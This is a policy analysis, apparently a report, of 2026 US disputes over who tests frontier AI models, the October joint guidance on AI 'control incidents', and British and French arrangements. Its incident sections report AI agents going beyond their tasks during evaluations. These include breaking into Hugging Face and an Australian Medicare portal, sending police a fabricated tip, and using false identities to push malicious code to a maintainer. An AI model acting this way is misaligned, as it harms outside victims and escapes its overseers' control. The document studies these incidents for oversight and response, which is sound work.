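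Liu's second proposal deals with this more directly. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner after taking public comments. An applicant would have to show a specific need in protecting critical infrastructure, adequate security of its own, and records of how it used the model. A business relationship with the developer could not be the reason for choosing an applicant. CISA had no clear membership criteria when it started the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, in 2021, and it drew the first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. Liu estimates that writing criteria for AI would cost about $2.5 million, and publishing them seems unlikely to reveal any secrets.

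## The dispute over who tests and who publishes in 2026

The June orders let the NSA Director decide which models are dangerously good at hacking, but they did not settle who should test AI, which officials had been fighting over for weeks. In May, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. One source described a "knife fight" between Commerce Department officials and national security aides. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), while a third group of aides thought any regulation would slow American companies down.

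Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from anonymous sources. The table separates their claims and other press reports from what officials and companies have said or done publicly.

| 2026 | On the record | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce replaces Collin Burns with Chris Fall as director of CAISI | The White House forced Burns out |
| May | NIST announces testing agreements with three developers, then removes the announcement | The White House ordered the removal |
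| Early June | The White House praises its agencies' cooperation | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
| 12 June | Commerce puts export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Rivalry among advisers decided the matter |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | The administration clears a full launch on 8 July |
| July | Commerce confirms that Fall is leaving | He resigned |
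| August | The White House completes its testing framework; the NSA's deputy director asks for access to all models | — |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | — |
| 8 November | — | CAISSI staff report informally to a White House office |

### CAISI's directors and the missing announcement

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as CAISI's director in April. The Commerce Department thanked him for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). But a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House had asked him to resign, which some officials blamed on its feud with Anthropic. CAISI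 tests Anthropic's models, so a conflict of interest was a reasonable concern, though Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country for the job.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its agreements of 5 May, and he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Within days the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. According to The Next Web, CAISI's staff were told to take it down but not why. The Journal's sources later said the orders came from the White House.

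The removal of the web page did not itself cancel any agreement. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that summer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that the centre was still testing frontier models as before. The executive order that Trump refused to sign on 21 May would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web's account of the draft, but the order he signed on 2 June only requires the agencies to consult NIST.

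Fall left in July after about three months. Commerce confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting director. According to NIST, Raman had been in office only since 30 June. CAISSI still had no permanent director in November.

### What the centre stopped publishing

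About a week after Trump signed the June order, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order had created a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny the instruction, but said that "the entire administration is working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

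The centre still publishes some of its work, although Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. It issued an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and in October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing guidance on AI incidents. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February.

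CAISI kept publishing its methods and guidance, along with at least one assessment of a foreign model. Either the June instruction lapsed or officials never meant it to cover Chinese models. CAISI seems to have stopped publishing its findings about new American models, but it had never published many of those, and had apparently published only a minority of its evaluations.

The silence came at a bad time, because that summer's models were the ones that had alarmed the government. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found, but none from CAISI. The documents don't show whether CAISI found nothing or kept its findings private.

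### Export controls and the staged release of GPT-5.6

The order of 2 June expressly did not create a mandatory licence for new models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both for nineteen days.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department but had little to do with this decision. Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but neither appears to have changed the outcome. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA also temporarily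 lost access to Mythos 5 under the controls.

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had requested the limit and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, a delay of about twelve days. This all happened before the framework for early access existed. De Mooy notes that the episode left unclear when a review starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. By early August, she writes, roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

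Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing in practice. He says no single step created a licence, but after what happened to Anthropic every developer had reason to treat a request as an order. Conner is a critic of the administration, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI's own statement supports his main point, since it shows that the company changed its launch because the government asked. It doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Nobody has produced evidence of a threat, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. Conner's argument depends heavily on the term "de facto", but the incentive he describes is real.

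### The August framework and the NSA's requests

The White House completed the framework at the beginning of August and kept it secret. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing would matter a great deal to UK AISI, which tests many of the same models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that several senators wrote to the administration for details and that lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" approach.

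In August the White House told the main developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But testing would also be useful before an American developer releases an open model, and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The exclusion probably leaves these models to the NIST centre.

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was having many conversations with frontier developers. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government facility, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not claim that developers had begun handing over unreleased models under the framework, and nobody has since confirmed that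 they have.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House

On 4 October Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

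Trump said the force would coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies, among many other groups. CAISSI is supposed to be industry's primary contact for testing. The two roles can coexist if the force sets policy and CAISSI runs the tests, but a company with a problem now has reason to call Clayton first. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, and to work with Clayton (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

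Three days later, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. The claim is plausible, since the White House had reportedly already intervened in the centre's choice of director, its website and its publications. But it rests on two unnamed former government officials, who knew of the conversations and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

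Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the informality is a problem either way, because a formal transfer would leave a document that Congress or a court could examine, while a phone call asking a tester to wait a week leaves very little record.

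### The case for the NSA

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the most capable hacking tools to the NSA, the home of "our real computational brains" (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)). He is surely right about the NSA's hacking expertise, because no other agency has comparable experience of breaking into well-defended networks. But his argument supports giving the NSA access, not putting it in charge, and in the same remarks he said the Commerce Department should have a role too.

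Testing a model also takes skills that hackers don't necessarily have. An evaluator has to draw out abilities that the model doesn't show at first, check whether it saw the test questions in training, and estimate how much its score would change on another attempt. CAISI has a good claim to this expertise. Transformer reports that many people credit it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

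National security officials also argue that intelligence agencies must evaluate models like Mythos before release because of the threat they pose. Mythos found more than 10,000 unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web. The officials assume that only people who follow foreign hackers can judge how dangerous a model is, which is partly true because civilian testers lack access to the NSA's intelligence.

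However, the NSA could use this knowledge without running the test. It could suggest tasks to the civilian testers, or take their results and add a classified judgement. Both options would require the two centres to share information, and Trump had rescinded the only presidential instruction that required agencies to send their results to NIST. If the government had kept that requirement, the NSA's threat data would be a weaker reason for it to run the tests.

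The third premise is that the NSA has secure facilities and NIST does not. But Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI's May agreements already provided for classified testing. Frontier models also need many modern chips as well as a secure building, and the intelligence agencies were short of suitable facilities. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they and the Pentagon had not set aside enough money in past years to build facilities for the newest chips, and they mostly ran their classified models on Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reported that after Mythos appeared, the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had to set up a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks.

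Cairncross's office had proposed basing testing at ODNI, but the case for ODNI is weaker than the case for the NSA. ODNI coordinates other agencies and has no comparable technical staff. Under its previous director, Tulsi Gabbard, it had also closed its centres for biosecurity, foreign influence and cyber threat intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2026). An evaluation centre would have needed the knowledge of those units most.

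### The case for a civilian institute

Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. OpenAI sided with them. In June it called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also has an interest in being tested by a civilian centre that has no power to delay a launch.

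The prediction about cooperation has not come true so far, at least in public. Developers are talking to the NSA, and even Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, lets the agency use Mythos under special arrangements. But after the export controls, nobody can tell how much of this cooperation is willing. The controls also weaken the argument because the civilian Commerce Department imposed them. A developer may feel safer working with NIST, but NIST's staff can't protect it from the rest of their department.

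The civilian side's second argument is about publication. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control. The events of 2026 confirm that worry, but they also weaken the argument for keeping CAISI in NIST, because the reported instruction stopped it from publishing while it was still there. Being in a civilian agency makes publication possible, but only a legal duty to publish would make it hard to stop.

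Risks other than hacking are a stronger reason for a civilian lead. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capability, while the U.S. Department of Commerce tells CAISI to cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, made a broader version of this argument to the Associated Press, saying that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He is probably right, but moving the tests back to NIST would not fix the problem, because Lutnick left civil rights out of CAISI's tasks in 2025.

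Finally, the NSA, unlike the NIST centre, has a use for the flaws that a model finds. Current and former officials told *The New York Times* that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise for Rudd's task force, and a Cyber Command officer leads it. A retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential to attack as well as defence. If the same specialists also examine a developer's unreleased model, they will be interested in what it can break both for the evaluation and for the agency's own use.

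This conflict is too obvious to leave to good intentions, but a civilian tester would remove only part of it. The NSA wants access to all the models regardless of who tests them, and it would still find flaws with the models it gets. Under a civilian lead, the official who reports a model's flaws to the developer would not work for an agency that might prefer to keep them to itself.

### Objections to both

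Sacks objected to heavy testing regardless of who did it, warning that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hold back innovation. He had left his White House job for a seat on the president's technology council. By June, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had taken over his cause inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). That summer, one developer's models were offline for nineteen days and another's launch was held back for about twelve, which gave this camp some evidence. Commerce's export powers caused one delay and a government request caused the other, rather than slow testing by a laboratory, and a clear test with a deadline might have shortened both.

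In June, Axios reported a clash within the security camp between Bessent and Cairncross, who both wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to banks. The Treasury could get the warnings it needs from either the NSA or NIST.

Most of these arguments support dividing the work between the NSA and the civilian centre rather than giving it all to one of them. The NSA has the better claim to classified cyber tests, and the civilian centre to biological and chemical tests, publishing methods and telling developers what testers found. Himes's position, that agencies across the government should examine these models, is closest to this division, but it doesn't settle who decides when two agencies disagree, which was the issue in the officials' "knife fight".

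### Money and staff

A civilian centre can lead only if it has enough funding. CAISSI's $10 million a year is about what NIST's whole computer security division received in direct funding in 2004, when NIST was pulling out of NIAP for lack of money. After two decades of inflation, that amount buys less than it did then.

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, which in the summer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press later put it at eight times. The two outlets probably used different years, exchange rates or definitions of the budget, but both reported a large gap. No comparable figure is public for the NSA's centre, because the agency's budget is classified.

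The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a larger institution under the Commerce Department, arguing that the United States cannot fully characterise the behaviour and risks of AI systems. It also presents the laboratory as a way to promote American exports. That may help win this administration's support, but a laboratory expected to increase sales of American models has a reason to judge them leniently.

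More money alone would not give the centre more influence because, as Transformer points out, no official or company is legally required to listen to it. The private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promote don't solve this either, since the companies can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester doesn't depend on the company for income, though that independence matters less if the White House can tell it what to publish.

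### Bills in Congress

CAISSI exists because successive Commerce Secretaries wanted it to, and another could close it. Some members of Congress have drafted bills to give the centre a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Other bills deal with parts of the problem:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It identifies them by the earlier federal threshold for computing power.
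- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.
- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are, in Conner's description, early attempts at rules for frontier models and for the government's power to restrict them.

Neither De Mooy, who describes the first two, nor Conner mentions anything in any of the four that would divide testing between the NSA and the NIST centre. The incident bill would at least give a civilian department a duty that the White House could not cancel by issuing an instruction.

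Conner wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a dangerous model for a limited time, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This would give the government a lawful way to do what it did to Anthropic with export controls, and give the developer a way to challenge the restriction. It would also make the quality of the tests much more important, because a judge would want to see the evidence and the NSA would want to keep it secret. Courts can examine classified evidence privately, but a developer's lawyers would struggle to challenge a test they couldn't see.

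Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the present Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities elected in November.

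## Incidents during AI training and testing: the joint guidance of October 2026

Between July and October 2026, while officials argued over who should test AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who wrote the article, thinks the true number of incidents is above 80, but that is a personal tally.

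On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA's SISC and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such incidents. The three bodies agreed on what companies should do and whom they should tell, but did not settle which of them acts when a report comes in.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies coined the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The National Law Review explains that these policies may be explicit or implicit. If an operator tells an agent to break into a practice server and it attacks a real company instead, the attack can breach a policy even if the operator never prohibited it in writing.

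An event can qualify without harming anyone. That makes the term much broader than "loss of control", which the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses only for failures of oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. But the word "significant" gives a company some room to decide that an embarrassing event was too minor to report.

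In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the source is the AI system. One event can be both. An agent that breaks into another company's network has caused a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the victim. Other control incidents have no cybersecurity victim, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment, writes to an outsider or moves a machine in a way it shouldn't. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of security policies, so an agent that breaks its operator's security rules may cause one without affecting anyone else's computer.

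A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's attempt to contact a stranger would probably qualify if it failed only because a filter blocked the message. Collecting such cases is useful because they expose weaknesses before they cause harm.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. This excludes prompt injection, the technique used in the agent hijacking that CAISI had tested. An agent that sends an attacker a password because of a hidden instruction in an email is still following instructions, though not from its operator. The agencies also exclude models with deliberately planted backdoors. They made these exclusions because they wanted to know whether the agent itself had departed from its mandate, and existing security procedures already deal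 with attackers.

This is a sensible way to sort incidents after an investigation, but it is hard to apply during one. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, which pointed out that investigators usually start with an account, its permissions and a log of actions, and do not know why the agent acted. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing accounts, but the objection is sound. Why the agent acted also affects who should receive the report, so a company that is unsure would do best to treat the event as both kinds of incident until it knows.

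### How the agencies wrote the practices

CAISSI developed the document with SISC and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov. The assignment came from the AI Action Plan of 2025, which put NIST in charge of this work, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) told a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 in *AI Incident Management*. NIST therefore had the lead on the guidance, four months after the June orders reduced it to an adviser on the cyber benchmark.

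The practices in the joint guidance follow NIST's existing guide to incident response and its Cybersecurity Framework, and draw on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. Members of a NIST consortium task group on monitoring and containing agents commented on the text. The guidance also refers to an earlier report by CISA and NIST on protecting identity tokens, the digital passes that let software act for a user.

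SISC's contribution to the guidance is not publicly known. The advice on finding hidden ways back into a network fits what the NSA knows about intruders, but CISA has similar expertise and could have written it.

At the end of April, the NSA and security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on the design and use of AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). The National Law Review nonetheless calls the October document the government's first effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, including models that have reduced safeguards and aren't available to the public.

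The ten practices belong to five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Operators should limit what agents can reach, monitor them in ways they cannot interfere with, preserve evidence and shut down unwanted activity. They should resume only after checking that their controls work and that senior leaders accept the remaining risk. Recovery has one problem that ordinary security teams do not face, because the model may learn from an incident that happens during training. The agencies therefore advise companies to recover in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

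### Who receives which report

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. They create several channels for what may be a single event.

| Information | Who receives it | Status | New task for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident | CISA and law enforcement | Required where a law applies | None |
| Control incident or near-miss | CAISSI and SISC | Voluntary | None |
| Notice of a compromise, with timelines and transcripts | Organisations whose systems the agent compromised or exploited | Voluntary, unless another law applies | None |
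| Public account | Anyone | Voluntary, as early as feasible where appropriate | None |

The legal duty in the first row may cover fewer AI incidents than it seems to. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but a company that trains AI models is not necessarily such an operator. A Senate bill would impose a 72-hour limit on large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

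The reports also differ in content. A report to CISA describes which systems an intruder entered. Companies' voluntary reports to CAISSI and SISC should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on the systems it compromised. If the agent also found a new software flaw, the company reports it through the separate channels for vulnerabilities.

The practices are instructions for companies and evaluators, and they set no procedure for the agencies. Neither centre has to acknowledge a report, pass it to the other or investigate it. Neither has to warn other developers whose models might behave in the same way, or check that the victims know about the incident. The list of CAISSI's duties on NIST's website does not mention incident reports.

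Speakers at the May workshop had distinguished information sharing from incident reporting, which the practices partly merge. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments that helps everyone learn, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. The voluntary channel to CAISSI and SISC has designated recipients, but it imposes no formal duty to report and does not guarantee that companies will receive information in return.

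Lawyers may also make companies cautious. The National Law Review notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, and advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve protection from disclosure in court. It also expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. That benchmark gives companies a reason to follow the practices, but it may also lead them to write shorter reports.

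### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a hard test of these channels because the victim noticed it before the developer did. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. It lasted four days and involved more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to ISI Cyber's *Security Advisory*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI's role became public later that month, and OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August.

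The attack clearly meets the October definition. The agents had permission to hack within an exercise, and Hugging Face was not part of it.

Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew about the break-in but thought an ordinary intruder was responsible. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI had not yet connected them with the break-in. The October practices would have helped mainly by improving OpenAI's monitoring, which might have revealed the attack while it was happening. Once OpenAI knew, it would have had clear advice to notify Hugging Face, give the company's investigators a timeline and transcripts, and report the agents' conduct to both centres.

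The reporting practices would not have shortened the wait between 16 and 20 July, however, because they apply only once a company knows what its agents did. Government could have started with the victim instead. CISA receives reports from victims, and NIST's centre, then still called CAISI, had testing agreements with five large developers. Someone who knew about the break-in could have phoned all five and asked whether they were running hacking tests that week. The October document does not make anyone responsible for such calls.

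TechRadar complains that the document isn't intended for organisations like Hugging Face, since they were not training or testing agents. The complaint is fair about advice to victims but less fair about notification, because the agencies tell developers to inform everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target.

### The delay over Australian Medicare

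Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, waited much longer for notice. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained unauthorised access to the agency's Medicare portal, and told the Australian government in September. TechRadar reports that the notice came 84 days after the breach, which means the breach happened in June or early July.

The delay had two parts, which needed different remedies. For the first several weeks OpenAI did not know what had happened, so no reporting rule could have made it report the incident. Better monitoring and a search through old test records might have uncovered it sooner. Other developers had similar delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

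The second part of the delay began when OpenAI learned of the access. The October practices would have given it a clear instruction to notify the affected party. But TechRadar's account of the notification practice mentions no deadline, so a company could spend several weeks confirming the facts before writing to Canberra and still claim to have followed the advice. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim notified after 84 days may have less than a week to save its evidence.

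The Australian case also raises the question of which American agency should have warned Australia. Under the October practices, OpenAI could have reported the access to CAISSI and SISC while it was still working out what to tell Australia. Either centre could then have noticed that the victim was an allied government. The NSA was well placed to warn Australia because it had just written guidance on AI agents with Australian security officials. CAISSI, as industry's main contact, was better placed to press OpenAI for details. Each could reasonably have expected the other to act first, and an agency might also have hesitated to disclose information that a company had reported voluntarily.

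### When the evaluator causes the incident

Safety institutes, like developers, can lose control of a test. In July UK AISI gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet and some safeguards switched off. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm and published its account on 4 August.

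The article is right that 10 in 122 should not be read as a failure rate for commercial AI, because the researchers set up the tests to reveal the agents' full abilities. According to Lebanon24, one developer disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. The two figures come from different conditions and perhaps different ways of counting, so they can't show whose agents behave better.

Under the American definition, the British case was a control incident because the agent had already acted outside its task when it approached the maintainer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reserves "incident" for actual harm and would presumably call the case a hazard. To make such cases comparable, Eurasia Review proposes a common record of the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond them, how the operator detected and contained it, the effects on outsiders and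 the conditions for resuming. Investigators would keep observed behaviour separate from their theories about what the agent intended.

UK AISI reported its own failure promptly. A private evaluator has more reason to keep quiet, because it may depend on the developer for access and income, and its contract may restrict what it can disclose. Incidents in shared tests may also go unreported. TechRadar says that Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. After an incident of that kind, each organisation may assume that the other will report it.

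The October practices also apply to evaluators, but only as voluntary advice. A duty to report would be better, and could require whoever runs a test to tell the developer, the affected outsiders and a government body within a fixed time, whatever the contract says about confidentiality. Government evaluators need the same duty. CAISSI tests frontier models itself, and if one of its tests went wrong, reporting would be voluntary and the report would go to CAISSI itself and SISC.

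### Whether two recipients are better than one

That last case is a good argument for a second recipient, because SISC would hear about an incident caused by CAISSI from outside CAISSI's own chain of command. Two recipients also make a report harder to lose or suppress, which matters when CAISSI has little money, no permanent director and staff who reportedly answer informally to a White House office. The NSA has its own reasons for secrecy, since its hackers could find an agent's new method of attack useful, but a civilian centre with a copy of the report could still press for a warning.

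The centres also know different things. CAISSI can judge whether a model's behaviour resembles what it has seen in other tests. SISC can use intelligence to check whether a foreign service planted the instructions that an agent seemed to have invented. This is perhaps the best reason to include SISC, because investigators can't call an action uninstructed until they have ruled out instructions from an adversary.

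However, two recipients without assigned tasks can easily accomplish less than one. Each may wait for the other, or both may send the company the same questions. A company might also tell them slightly different things, or tell neither because it does not want the NSA to have the details. SISC may classify its analysis, which would prevent CAISSI from using it to warn other developers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the May workshop wanted coordinated ways to share information and consistent terms for incidents. Sending the same report to both recipients does not provide either.

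The redundancy is worth keeping for receiving reports, but one body should be responsible for following them up. CAISSI is the natural choice because it already deals with the developers and can speak openly to victims. It could acknowledge each report, confirm that the affected parties know about the incident and warn other companies, while SISC checks for an adversary and CISA handles the intrusion. CAISSI would need more staff and an instruction from somebody with authority over all three bodies.

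NIST has begun planning the next version of its general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may divide its incident response guide into a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST will also examine what AI incident reports need to contain. The division would suit the two kinds of expertise involved, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face belongs in both parts. NIST can describe how the parts fit together, but it cannot order the NSA or CISA to follow up a report. The president can, and he is due to receive the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations on incident reporting by the beginning of February 2027.

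## The United Kingdom and France

The three American agencies that share the work on AI incidents have no common superior below the president. Britain and France both put more of this work under the prime minister. Britain moved its civilian institute into the prime minister's department in July 2026. In France, a secretariat that serves the prime minister helps steer a network of testing bodies. The main French cybersecurity agency belongs to that secretariat and has no role in foreign intelligence.

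### How UK AISI and the NCSC divide the work

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute tests the most capable models, often before release, and developers take part voluntarily. Its partner on cyber matters is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 as the public-facing part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The two have been linked from the start, because GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became UK AISI.

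The NCSC does work that the United States splits between CISA and the NSA. It advises civilian ministries, the armed forces and private companies, so British departments have a single technical authority for their networks.

| Task | UK AISI | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what new models can do | Leads | Contributes cyber expertise |
| Research on models that escape human control | Leads | No stated lead |
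| Advice on defending computers | Publishes test results and refers readers to the NCSC | Leads |
| Security certification for businesses | None | Runs Cyber Essentials |
| Warning organisations about possible attacks | None | Runs a free early-warning service |
| Responding to incidents caused by AI agents | Shared, under a plan of October 2026 | Shared |

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which gives it access to secret information about foreign hackers. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Dan Jarvis said industry could not replicate "sovereign classified intelligence". But GCHQ also breaks into foreign computers, which creates the same conflict over unrepaired software flaws that the NSA faces.

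In 2018 GCHQ published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw. Experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC consider the flaw first, and hard cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process. Britain therefore relies on its cyber defenders to chair the process, whereas the NSA runs the secretariat in the American one. But the British decision stays largely inside the intelligence community, while the American board includes the Treasury, Commerce and other civilian departments. GCHQ wrote the procedure five years before UK AISI existed, and it does not specify how to handle a flaw that a model finds during one of the institute's tests.

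UK AISI and the NCSC do not appear to have published a formal agreement or a scheme for exchanging staff, but they do produce work together. In the spring of 2026 they wrote a blog post on how defenders could use AI to harden systems, detect intruders and automate repairs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced the post as the other side of the institute's research on attacks. An informal arrangement is quick to use when both sides want to work together, but outsiders cannot tell who decides if they disagree.

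### The renaming of February 2025

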